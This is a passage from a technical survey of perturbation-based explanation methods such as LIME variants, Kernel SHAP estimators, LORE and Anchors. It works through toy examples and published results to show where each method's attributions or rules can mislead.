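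LIME had 1,000 copies in each test, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the tumor data and 100,000 for sepsis. Zhou and colleagues didn't report how LIME performs with that many copies, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the stopping test and how much from the extra copies. The stopping test is useful in practice because it uses more copies for difficult cases. If two features matter equally, no number of copies will separate them, and the search continues until it reaches the maximum. Users of S-LIME must also choose the kernel width and the type of perturbation themselves.

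#### BayLIME: adding earlier knowledge

BayLIME combines the new fit with a prior, an estimate of the coefficients made before the run. In the simplest case, the result is a weighted average:

coefficient = (m × prior + n × new estimate) / (m + n),

where m is the number of samples the prior counts for and n is the effective number in the new run. Suppose the prior is 0.10 and counts for 200 samples, and each run adds 300. If one run estimates 0.30 and the next 0.20, BayLIME returns 0.22 and 0.16. The difference between the runs shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. Explanations also become less sensitive to kernel width, because the prior doesn't depend on it.

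The prior can come from explanations of similar inputs, from another explanation method, or from a tool that checks the model for known faults. Zhao and colleagues found that BayLIME without an informative prior was no more consistent than LIME. They also tested BayLIME on image classifiers with a planted visual trigger, so they knew which part of the picture caused the prediction. When the prior came from a trigger-detection tool, BayLIME's explanations overlapped more with the real trigger than LIME's did, scoring 0.406 against 0.385 on one classifier and 0.637 against 0.599 on another.

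A prior adds almost no computing time, but it can be wrong. Zhao and colleagues concede that BayLIME's explanations may then be "consistently and robustly bad". The risk is greatest in small runs. With hardly any new samples, BayLIME returns the prior almost unchanged every time, so its explanations look stable even though it has learned almost nothing about the black box.

#### GLIME: sampling where the weight is

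Most of LIME's copies of a photograph lack about half the patches. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) argue in *GLIME* that a narrow kernel wastes nearly all of these copies. In their version of the kernel, a copy with k missing patches has the weight exp(−k/σ²). If a photograph has 60 patches and σ is 0.5, a typical copy lacks 30 patches and has a weight of about 10⁻⁵². The fitting errors then count for so little that the penalty on large coefficients shrinks the coefficients toward zero.

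GLIME builds the weights into the sampling. It keeps each patch with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

and lets every copy count equally. At σ = 0.5 this probability is 0.982, so a copy lacks one patch on average. Both methods approach the same coefficients as the number of copies grows, but GLIME gets there with far fewer. At σ = 0.25, Tan and colleagues found that LIME's top 20 patches had an overlap of only about 0.4 between runs even with more than 2,000 copies, while GLIME was stable with 200 to 400.

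The formula casts doubt on that last result. At σ = 0.25, GLIME would keep each patch with a probability of 0.9999999, and only about one copy in 150,000 would be missing a patch. All 400 copies in a run would almost always be unaltered photographs, which can't show which patch matters. If the experiment followed the formula, the agreement between runs isn't evidence that the explanation is good. This doubt doesn't apply to wider kernels, where GLIME also needed fewer copies than LIME, or to a variant that adds Gaussian noise to the photograph instead of removing patches.

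The severity of the problem that GLIME solves also depends on how LIME measures distance. With the cosine distance that LIME's package uses for text, heavily altered copies keep a substantial weight at the default kernel width, so the problem is much smaller. Like LIME, GLIME is also limited by its dependence on kernel width and on what replaces a missing patch.

#### ALIME and choosing informative samples

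*ALIME* (Shankaranarayana and Runje, 2019) tries to improve the weights by training an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the record from it. ALIME draws a large pool of Gaussian samples in advance and compresses them. To explain a record, it picks the samples whose compressed versions are closest to the record's and gives the nearest ones the most weight. The autoencoder changes which samples count as near but doesn't generate them, so the samples can still be unrealistic.

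On three small medical datasets, ALIME's coefficients varied less than LIME's over ten runs, and its surrogates fitted the black box better. But the stability test used one randomly chosen patient per dataset. ALIME also requires training data and a trained autoencoder, which a user with access only to the black box may not have. *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME* (Ranjbar and Safabakhsh, 2022) later replaced ALIME's linear surrogate with a tree and reported better fidelity and stability.

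*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) introduces a more recent method, EAGLE. It starts with ten random perturbed copies of the input and estimates how uncertain each coefficient is. It then generates 1,000 candidates, sends the black box only the ten that are close to the original and would reduce the uncertainty most, and repeats. Chugh and colleagues compared the top five features across runs, using 50 inputs from each dataset. They timed the methods on criminal records, with 500 copies each.

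| Method | Overlap, census records | Overlap, photographs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| BayLIME | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| GLIME | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| EAGLE | 0.82 | 0.83 | 8.16 |

An overlap of 0.67 means that two runs typically share four of their five features. GLIME was the most stable method on photographs but less stable than LIME on the census records and on the three other tables in the comparison.

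EAGLE did well on both, but it took 72 times as long as LIME. LIME's time rose by about 0.02 seconds for every 100 extra copies, so it could have processed about 40,000 copies in the time EAGLE took for 500. Chugh and colleagues didn't compare the methods at equal running time. EAGLE makes most sense when querying the black box is slow or costs money.

### Why a stable explanation can be wrong

Fixing the seed of LIME's random number generator makes its results repeatable. Every run then uses the same copies and returns the same coefficients, with the same errors. Using more copies reduces only the random error. The coefficients can still mislead after they settle, as the one for the young applicant's income did in the decision-tree example.

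*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) found this combination of high stability and weak faithfulness in LIME in a benchmark on 32 datasets. The researchers made small changes to each input and measured how much its explanation changed. They grouped the models by predictive performance. For inputs that all the models classified correctly, the average change ranged from 0.12 to 0.45 across the groups for LIME, and from 0.99 to 1.40 for Kernel SHAP. They also scored, from −1 to 1, whether replacing features with large attributions changed the output. LIME's averages ranged from −0.08 to 0.28, and Kernel SHAP's from 0.28 to 0.57.

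LIME was thus steadier but less faithful by this measure. A second test, which removed features in order of importance, showed little difference between the two methods. Pereira and colleagues used only 200 samples and a narrow kernel, and they suspect that LIME's sensitivity to such settings explains its uneven faithfulness. Other settings might have narrowed the gap in faithfulness, which LIME's low sensitivity to small changes did not reveal.

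## Kernel SHAP: the same regression weighted to give Shapley values

LIME's coefficients depend on a kernel width that users have no principled way to choose. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, started from properties that attributions should have. They showed that only Shapley values have all of them, and derived the weights that make LIME's linear regression return those values. The resulting method, Kernel SHAP, has no kernel width to set and is a central part of the widely used SHAP package.

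### The Shapley value of a word

Let v(S) be the black box's output when the input keeps only the features in the set S. Suppose someone starts from the empty input, adds the features one at a time in random order, and credits each feature with the change it causes. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [s! (M − s − 1)! / M!] · (v(S with i) − v(S)).

The sum runs over every set S that lacks feature i. M is the total number of features and s is the number in S. The fraction in brackets is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features of S come before i. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one feature, and 1/3 when S has two.

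The "not good" review has only two orders:

| Order | Credit to "not" | Credit to "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 |
| "good" first | 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| Average | −0.4 | +0.1 |

The two Shapley values sum to −0.3, the change from 0.5 with neither word to 0.2 with both. Shapley values always sum to the full change because the credits in each order do.

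LIME's equal-weight fit gave the same two coefficients, but its intercept of 0.65 makes the surrogate differ from the black box by 0.15 both when neither word is present and when both are. A surrogate built from the Shapley values matches the black box in those two cases, at 0.5 and 0.2 respectively, but is off by 0.3 when either word appears alone.

With more than two features, the coefficients differ too. Suppose a black box returns 1 if a review contains "not", "very" and "good", and 0 otherwise. Whatever order the words are added in, the last one changes the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Each word is last in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The equal-weight fit gives each word 1/4, the average output when that word is kept, so the three coefficients add up to only 0.75, although the output changes by 1.

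If the output requires p features at once, each has a Shapley value of 1/p but a coefficient of 1/2^(p−1) in the equal-weight fit, so the ratio between the two grows quickly with p. In the earlier photograph example, LIME ranked a small mark above a large shape that crossed five patches, although the shape added five times as much to the output. The Shapley values are the same for all six patches, so the shape's five patches together get five times as much as the mark.

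### The weights and the two constraints

Lundberg and Lee proved that a linear regression on all the masks returns the Shapley values exactly if a mask that keeps s of the M features has the weight

π(s) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of masks that keep s features. For ten features, the weights are:

| Features kept | Masks of this size | Weight of each | Total for this size |
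|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 10 | 0.1000 | 1.00 |
| 2 or 8 | 45 | 0.0125 | 0.56 |
| 3 or 7 | 120 | 0.0036 | 0.43 |
| 4 or 6 | 210 | 0.0018 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0014 | 0.36 |

Kernel SHAP gives a copy that keeps one word out of ten the same weight as a copy that lacks only one, whereas LIME's kernel always gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Kernel SHAP is still local in that it explains a single input, but it describes how the black box's output changes all the way from the empty input to the full one, not how the black box behaves near the full one.

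The formula divides by zero for the empty mask and the full mask, so their weights are infinite and the surrogate must match the black box exactly on both. In practice, software constrains the intercept to equal v(nothing) and the coefficients to sum to v(everything) − v(nothing).

In the two-word review, the constraints are b₀ = 0.5 and b₁ + b₂ = −0.3. The other two masks have equal weight. "Not" alone gives 0.4, so it calls for b₁ = −0.1, and "good" alone gives 0.9, so it calls for b₂ = +0.4. Those two values sum to +0.3, so the fit has to compromise. Replacing b₂ with −0.3 − b₁, it minimizes

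(b₁ + 0.1)² + (b₁ + 0.7)².

The minimum is halfway between −0.1 and −0.7, at b₁ = −0.4, which leaves b₂ = +0.1. The values −0.1 and −0.7 are also the credits that "not" received in the two orders, so the regression averages the same numbers as the Shapley formula.

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) gives a short proof for any number of features. It goes roughly as follows.

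1. The weight of a mask depends only on how many features it keeps, so every pair of features appears together with the same total weight. In most regressions, features overlap unequally, and this tangles their coefficients. Equal overlaps shift every coefficient by the same amount, and the constraint on the sum determines that amount.
2. What remains for each feature is a weighted sum of the black box's outputs. Write w for the mask's weight without the constant M − 1, which has no effect on the fit. The output for a mask enters the sum with the factor w · (M − s) if the mask keeps the feature, and −w · s if it doesn't.
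3. Inserting the formula for w turns these factors into 1 / [s · C(M, s)] and −1 / [(M − s) · C(M, s)]. Written out in factorials, they are the fractions in the Shapley formula, one for the outputs with the feature and one for the outputs without it.

While writing their paper, Lundberg and Lee discovered that the result parallels earlier work in economics. Charnes and colleagues had published a formulation of Shapley values as a constrained least-squares problem in 1988.

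### What "absent" means in a table

In a table, a tool has to decide what v(S) means when some columns are unknown. Lundberg and Lee define it as a conditional expectation, the average prediction over people who share the known values. Because this is hard to compute, Kernel SHAP in practice assumes that the features are independent. It keeps the known values and fills in the other columns from background rows, regardless of whether the combination makes sense. Researchers call this second version marginal. (A third option, the baseline version, fills every gap with one fixed value, such as the column's mean.)

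The two definitions can give different results even for a very simple model. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant's income is high, and uses no other feature. Of 100 background applicants, 40 have a high income and live in a wealthy district, 10 have a high income but live elsewhere, 10 live in a wealthy district but don't have a high income, and 40 have neither. The applicant whose decision we want to explain has both.

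| What is known | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| District | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of income** | **0.5** | **0.35** |
| **Shapley value of district** | **0** | **0.15** |

The conditional version credits the district because 40 of the 50 applicants there have a high income, so knowing the district changes the expected approval. Supporters of marginal sampling object that the model never uses the district. An auditor who saw 0.15 might conclude that the bank discriminates by address. Marginal sampling gives a feature zero if the model does not use it, as does LIME's separate sampling of columns.

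The argument for preserving correlations is that ignoring them lets the model's outputs on impossible rows affect the explanation. Suppose a table lists height in both centimeters and inches, half the people are tall, and a model returns 0.5 for every real person. For impossible rows, it returns 0.9 if the height is tall in centimeters but short in inches, and 0.1 if the reverse is true. For a tall person's prediction, marginal sampling gives centimeters +0.2 and inches −0.2, while conditional sampling gives both zero because neither column affects the prediction for anyone in the population.

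Covert and colleagues give a more general argument for the conditional version. They show that only this way of removing features is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, and that it lets the attributions be interpreted in terms of the information each feature carries. This is a good argument if v(S) is supposed to be the best prediction from partial knowledge. Someone who wants to know which inputs the model's formula responds to, such as the auditor, has no reason to accept that premise and should use marginal sampling, checking separately whether the result depends on impossible rows.

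Conditional sampling is also much harder to do. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) describes two approaches. One learns the distribution of the missing columns and draws samples from it. The other uses real rows to train a regression that predicts the black box's output from the known columns alone. It never runs the black box on an artificial input, but its most accurate form needs a separate regression for every mask, which means 254 regressions for eight features.

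Olsen and Christensen replaced these regressions with TabPFN, a network pre-trained on over 100 million synthetic tables that makes predictions for a new table without retraining. TabPFN gave the most accurate results in most of their tests on simulated data and five real datasets. In the other tests, it came close to the best method in a fraction of the time. Methods that assumed a bell-shaped distribution did better on simulated data that had one, but notably worse on data that didn't. Olsen and Christensen evaluated every mask, so their study only covered small tables.

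### Getting close with few queries

Twenty features have more than a million possible masks. Kernel SHAP therefore samples masks with probabilities proportional to their weights, then fits the surrogate to the sample while still satisfying the two constraints exactly. Much recent research is on getting closer to the true Shapley values with the same number of queries.

The simplest and most effective change is paired sampling, which follows each sampled mask with its opposite, keeping the removed features and removing the kept ones. The SHAP package already does this, but researchers could explain the benefit only in special cases until *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gave a general reason. The paper splits v into an odd part, which is half the difference between the outputs for a mask and its opposite, and an even part, which is half their sum.

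| Words kept | Output | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | +0.15 | 0.35 |
| "not" | 0.4 | −0.25 | 0.65 |
| "good" | 0.9 | +0.25 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.2 | −0.15 | 0.35 |

In the odd part, adding "not" changes the value by −0.4 whether or not "good" is present, and adding "good" always changes it by +0.1. These are the Shapley values. The interaction of −0.6 is entirely in the even part, where each word's two effects, +0.3 and −0.3, cancel out. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues show that the even part contributes nothing to the Shapley values of any black box, and that paired masks let the regression fit the two parts separately. Interactions between two features then no longer cause error in the estimate, although interactions among three or more still can.

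With pairing, 1,000 queries supply only 500 independent draws. The researchers therefore don't claim that pairing always helps, but it did better than unpaired sampling on every dataset in their comparison.

Musco and Witter changed which masks the tool draws. In regression, a row's leverage score measures how much the fit depends on that row, and sampling rows in proportion to their scores gives provably good fits. Computing the scores normally takes a lot of work, but they proved that here a mask that keeps s of the M features has a score of 1 / C(M, s). All sizes therefore have the same total score, so the tool can pick a size at random and then a random mask of that size. This is essentially how LIME perturbs text. With ten features, 22% of the draws keep one or nine features, compared with 39% under Kernel SHAP's own weights. The regression corrects for the sampling probabilities, so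 it still estimates the Shapley values.

The method, Leverage SHAP, comes with a guarantee that the required number of queries grows only slightly faster than the number of features, but the error in the attributions also depends on how far the black box is from additive. Musco and Witter tested it on boosted decision trees, for which a specialized algorithm can compute exact Shapley values. The table shows the average squared error with ten queries per feature, divided by the squared size of the true attributions.

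| Method | Housing (8 features) | Census (12 features) | Communities (101 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, unpaired | 0.0300 | 0.0596 | 0.1180 |
| Kernel SHAP, paired | 0.0007 | 0.0064 | 0.0257 |
| Kernel SHAP in the SHAP package | 0.0030 | 0.0104 | 0.0231 |
| Leverage SHAP, unpaired | 0.0124 | 0.0425 | 0.0672 |
| Leverage SHAP, paired | 0.0002 | 0.0042 | 0.0139 |

On the census data, the typical error falls from about 24% of the size of the attributions to about 6% between the first row and the last. Most of the gain comes from pairing, which cut Kernel SHAP's squared error by a factor of 5 to 44. Switching from paired Kernel SHAP to paired Leverage SHAP cut it by a further factor of 1.5 to 3. Across eight datasets and various numbers of queries, Leverage SHAP had half the error of the SHAP package on average.

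*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) deals with larger interactions by adding products of features to the surrogate. For the two-word review, this gives the exact surrogate from the first section, 0.5 − 0.1 · not + 0.4 · good − 0.6 · (not and good). PolySHAP then divides the coefficient of each product equally among its features, so "not" gets −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4 and "good" gets 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1. A surrogate with hundreds of products is unreadable, but the user only sees the Shapley values.

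If the fit uses every mask, the result is exact whichever products the surrogate includes. With a sample of masks, the products help only if they capture interactions that would otherwise distort the estimate. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco proved that adding all the pairs changes nothing once the sampling is paired, because paired Kernel SHAP already returns the same estimates. Any gain has to come from products of three features. They compared the two methods' mean squared errors, using the same number of queries for both:

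| Black box | Features | Paired Kernel SHAP | PolySHAP with triples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, housing | 8 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 138 times |
| Random forest, census | 14 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 63 times |
| Random forest, real estate | 15 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,900 times |
| Neural network, images | 9 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 times |
| Neural network, film reviews | 14 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 times |

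The benefit is very large for the forests and slight for the neural networks. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues later found a similar pattern in a benchmark with about 100 queries per feature. PolySHAP with triples had about a thousandth of Leverage SHAP's error on real estate, but slightly more error on film reviews and images. The researchers also found that interactions among five or more features are negligible in tree-based models but not in neural networks, which would explain the difference.

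PolySHAP also needs more masks than it has terms, so including every triple of 101 features would take more than 166,650 masks. Some newer estimators use boosted trees to choose which interactions to include, while others replace the linear surrogate with boosted trees.

All these errors are distances from the exact Shapley values for a given v, so even a very accurate estimate can describe the black box's behavior on rows that could not occur in real data.

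### Whether the axioms answer the user's question

The usual argument for the Shapley weights is that four axioms permit no others. Olsen and Christensen state them as follows:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(everything) − v(nothing).
- Symmetry: two features that have the same effect on every set get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of black boxes are the weighted sum of their attributions.

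Efficiency is needed to single out Shapley values. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) notes that a family of weighted averages satisfies the other three properties. The family includes Banzhaf values, which give equal weight to every set of the other features. The equal-weight fit returns Banzhaf values, which is why it gave each word of "not very good" 1/4.

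So the weights are justified if the user wants to divide up a total. Someone who asks how the review got from 0.5 to 0.2 wants numbers that sum to −0.3, which is what efficiency guarantees. But Shapley values can mislead someone who asks whether the review would score higher without "good". Deleting "good" raises the output from 0.2 to 0.4, but its Shapley value of +0.1 suggests that the output would fall. A purely additive black box with outputs of 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 for the same four masks has the same Shapley values, and its output does fall, to 0.1, when "good" is deleted. The reader can't tell from the attributions which of the two black boxes is in use.

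The axioms also don't determine which v or list of features to use. The marginal and conditional attributions for the loan both satisfy all four axioms. The district's conditional attribution of 0.15 doesn't break the dummy axiom, because knowing the district changes the conditional v. If a tool treats "very good" as a single feature, the Shapley value of "not" in the three-word example rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although the review and the black box are the same.

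Defenders of Shapley values can reply that any method that gives each feature one number hides interactions, and that the alternatives have worse flaws. Removing one word at a time shows the effect of deleting "good", but the resulting attributions don't add up to the total change, and the method can miss redundant features entirely. LIME's coefficients change with the kernel width. Lundberg and Lee also reported that Shapley values agreed better with human intuition than several other methods in their user studies.

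This is a sound defense of using Shapley values to divide a prediction among the features, but the values still don't show how the prediction would change if the input changed. Finding that out rarely requires a surrogate, since the user can delete "good", query the black box again, and read off 0.4.

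## LORE and Anchors: rules in place of a linear surrogate

LIME and Kernel SHAP give each feature one number, which cannot show that "good" affects a prediction differently after "not". A rule can include both words in a single condition. LORE and Anchors, two methods from 2018, explain predictions with such rules. LORE extracts its rule from a decision tree fitted to perturbed inputs, while Anchors searches for a rule directly.

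### TREPAN: one tree for a whole network

Fitting a tree to generated examples predates LIME. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN builds a single decision tree to imitate an entire neural network.

Ordinary tree-growing algorithms have few examples left for the lowest splits, because every split divides the training data. TREPAN avoids this by generating more examples. Before choosing a split, it draws random records that satisfy all the conditions on the path from the root and uses the network to label them, until it has at least 1,000 examples. It draws each feature separately, as LIME does for tables, so the records can be unrealistic.

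TREPAN always expands the node with the highest value of

share of inputs that reach the node × (1 − fidelity at the node).

If 10% of inputs reach a node and the tree agrees with the network on half of them, the node's value is 0.05. It comes before a node that 40% of inputs reach with 90% agreement, which has a value of 0.04. Craven and Shavlik stopped at 15 splits to keep the trees readable. A split can also test whether at least m of n conditions hold, such as two of three symptoms.

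| Data | Network's accuracy | Tree trained on the real labels | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees that imitated the network were more accurate than trees trained on the real labels, although the difference on promoters could be due to chance. They were also smaller. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had 10 splits and the ordinary tree had 155, though each of TREPAN's splits contained several conditions. But a tree that matches the network on 94% of patients can still disagree with it on the patient whose prediction someone wants explained.

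### LORE: a tree around one record

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduces LORE, which fits a new decision tree for each record it explains. LORE is designed for tabular data and black boxes that choose between two decisions.

1. It starts with 500 identical copies of the record.
2. Over ten generations, it swaps values between copies, replaces some values at random, and keeps the copies with the highest fitness. This search looks for similar records that get the same decision.
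3. It runs a second search for similar records that get the opposite decision.
4. It fits a decision tree to the 1,000 resulting records, labeled with the black box's decisions.
5. It follows the original record down the tree and turns the conditions on that path into a rule.
6. It looks through the paths that lead to the opposite decision and keeps those that the record misses by the fewest conditions. These are the counterfactual rules, which describe how the decision could change.

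The first search calculates a candidate's fitness by adding 1 if it gets the same decision as the original, adding 1 minus its distance from the original, and subtracting 1 if the two are identical. A candidate at distance 0.1 scores 1.9 with the same decision and 0.9 with the opposite one, and an exact copy scores 1. The second search rewards the opposite decision. Together, the two searches give the tree examples from both sides of the decision boundary, whereas LIME's random samples may contain very few from one side.

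Guidotti and colleagues illustrate the last two steps with a 22-year-old clerk who has an income of 800 and is refused a loan. The clerk's path through the decision tree gives the rule "deny if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900". Four other paths lead to approval. The clerk misses two of them by one condition (an income above 900, or a different job) and the other two by two conditions, so LORE reports the first two. LORE counts unmet conditions without considering how hard each is to meet, so changing jobs counts the same as earning slightly over 100 more.

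The researchers compared LORE with LIME by checking how often each surrogate agreed with the black box about the explained record itself:

| Black box | German credit: LORE / LIME | Criminal defendants: LORE / LIME | Census: LORE / LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 92.5% / 88.0% | 94.1% / 82.6% | 90.1% / 82.4% |
| Neural network | 98.0% / 100% | 98.7% / 90.2% | 91.8% / 99.8% |
| Support vector machine | 100% / 96.6% | 99.7% / 90.0% | 98.5% / 98.7% |

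LORE did better in six of the nine cases, including all three random forests, which are themselves built from trees. It also had higher fidelity over the neighborhood, but that comparison is weaker because the researchers scored each surrogate on the samples used to fit it and, as Burger points out, the same surrogate can get different scores on different sets of inputs.

The genetic search seems to matter less than balancing the examples of the two decisions. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the search with nearby real records and random ones, repeating examples of the rarer decision until both were equally common. The resulting trees agreed with the black box on 96.8% of explained records, compared with 96.2% for LORE.

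LORE's search helped more with the counterfactual rules, but these were also its weakest part. When the researchers changed records as the rules suggested, the black box gave the predicted new decision only 59% of the time, compared with 49% for the balanced random samples. LORE makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule, such as setting income just above 900, so the new record lies at the tree's threshold. A small error in the threshold can leave the black box's decision unchanged. An applicant should test such advice on the black box before acting on it.

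### Anchors: searching for a sufficient condition

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, also turned to rules in *Anchors* (2018). An anchor is a condition that the input satisfies and that almost guarantees the prediction, however the other features change. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the presence of "not" and "bad".

Two numbers describe a rule:

- Precision is the share of perturbed inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the original.
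- Coverage is the share of all perturbed inputs that satisfy the rule. (Some studies calculate it on real records or documents instead.)

Anchors looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 95%.

1. It starts with an empty rule, which every input satisfies.
2. It forms candidates by adding one feature of the input to the current rule.
3. For each candidate, it holds the features in the rule fixed, perturbs the rest, and records how often the prediction stays the same. It spends most of its queries on the candidates that are hardest to rank.
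4. It keeps the ten candidates with the highest precision and extends them in the next round.
5. When it is confident that a rule reaches 95%, it stores the rule and drops any candidate with lower coverage, since adding conditions can only reduce coverage further.

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced words with similar ones of the same part of speech, so the perturbed sentences stayed fairly natural. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) explains that the released software by default instead replaces each word outside the rule with a placeholder half the time, and that it looks for the shortest rule because calculating coverage takes a lot of computation.

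Anchors perturbs inputs much as LIME does, but instead of fitting a surrogate, it counts unchanged predictions for each candidate rule it tries. It doesn't train the resulting rule to match the black box's outputs across a neighborhood, though the rule could be called a very limited model, one that always returns the same prediction where it holds and no prediction elsewhere. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats Anchors in its survey as a boundary case of the methods that combine perturbation with a surrogate.

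### The rule for "not good"

Anchors works with predicted classes, so suppose the black box calls a review positive if its probability is above 0.5. Of the four versions of the "not good" review, only the one with "good" alone (0.9) is then positive. The full review (0.2), "not" alone (0.4) and the version with neither word (0.5) are negative. If each word outside the rule disappears half the time, the candidates score as follows:

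| Words the rule requires | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 1 |
| "not" | 1 | 1/2 |
| "good" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "not" and "good" | 1 | 1/4 |

The anchor is "not", because it reaches full precision with the higher coverage. *MAnchors* (2025) describes the search as gradually trading coverage for precision, but the third row shows that a badly chosen condition can lower both.

The linear surrogate with equal weights gave "not" −0.4 and "good" +0.1, and with a very narrow kernel it gave −0.7 and −0.2. The rule needs no kernel width and, like both surrogates, identifies "not" as the more important word. However, it omits any effect of "good", including the drop from 0.4 to 0.2 when "good" follows "not", because both values are classified as negative.

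If "not" alone gives 0.6 instead of 0.4, it is no longer sufficient, and the anchor becomes "not" and "good" together. In the equal-weight fit, "not" gets (0.6 + 0.2)/2 − (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = −0.3, and "good" gets (0.9 + 0.2)/2 − (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0. The Shapley values are also −0.3 and 0. The linear explanation makes "good" look irrelevant, although removing either word alone would turn the review positive. The rule shows that the two words work together. However, a change of 0.2 in one output replaced the rule, while the coefficients moved by only 0.1.

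### What a short rule leaves out

A rule gives a sufficient condition for a prediction, and the same prediction may have several. If a review calls a film "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for the model to classify the review as positive, each word is an anchor with a precision of 1. Anchors returns one of them, and the explanation does not show that the other exists.

Lopardo and colleagues found that this happens often when the black box is confident. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that for a linear classifier Anchors adds words in order of their coefficients, adjusted for how rare each word is. But in tests on positive film reviews, the words it chose had an average overlap of only 0.32 with the words ranked highest in that order. The overlap rose to 0.59 for reviews with a predicted probability below 0.75. An easy prediction stays the same even when many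 words are removed, so many rules qualify and the software picks among them more or less at random.

A rule can also omit a word because it is repeated. Suppose a model returns "positive" only if a review contains both "very" and "good", and "very" appears m times. If the rule requires only "good", its precision is the probability that at least one "very" remains, which is 1 − 1/2ᵐ. That is 93.8% for four occurrences and 96.9% for five. The fifth "very" raises the precision past 95%, so the explanation omits "very" although the model requires it. LIME's default for text avoids this by deleting all occurrences of a word together.

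Rules become long when a prediction is close to the decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whose probability of earning over $50,000 was 0.57. His anchor set conditions on nine of the twelve features in his record and would apply to hardly anyone else. They concede that a linear explanation may be more useful in such cases.

They also tested whether anchors help people predict a model's output. After seeing explanations, 26 students predicted outputs for new inputs, with instructions to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. Multiplying the published averages gives these approximate shares of all questions after one explanation:

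| Task | Explanation | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | LIME | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Income | Anchors | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Rearrest | LIME | 54% | 1% | 45% |
| Rearrest | Anchors | 24% | 1% | 75% |
| Questions about image 1 | LIME | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| Questions about image 1 | Anchors | 30% | 2% | 68% |
| Questions about image 2 | LIME | 41% | 13% | 46% |
| Questions about image 2 | Anchors | 27% | 0% | 73% |

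Ribeiro and colleagues emphasize that students with anchors were faster and nearly always right when they answered. But students with LIME gave more right answers in every task. Anchors mainly helped people recognize when they didn't know, which is valuable if a wrong guess is harmful. This may partly explain why Hase and Bansal, who required an answer to every question, found no such advantage.

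### Where to sample and what to fit

LORE changes both LIME's neighborhood and its surrogate, so its results don't show which change matters more. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) changes only the neighborhood. Its method searches in growing spheres around the record until it finds a point with a different predicted class. It then draws samples around that point and fits a linear surrogate to them.

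The experiments measured how well each surrogate separated the black box's classes close to the explained record, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On credit card defaults, LIME scored 0.67, LIME with a narrower kernel 0.70, and the new method 0.85. The new method also scored highest on the other four datasets, though on artificial data it beat the narrower kernel by only 0.01. A surrogate centered on the boundary helps someone who wants to know what separates a refusal from the nearest approval. It is less informative about a record far from any boundary, because its samples then come from far away from that record.

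Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) object in *bLIMEy* that this comparison ran LIME with its quartile bins turned off, so it doesn't apply to LIME's usual explanations for tables. (LIME's default neighborhood is wide with or without the bins.) Their framework, whose name stands for "build LIME yourself", treats the interpretable features, the sampler and the surrogate as separate parts that users can exchange. If a user samples real values first and assigns them to bins afterward, the tool no longer has to make up a value for each bin. Some combinations fail. If the sampler stays too close to a record that is far from the boundary, all the samples get the same class and the surrogate has nothing to separate.

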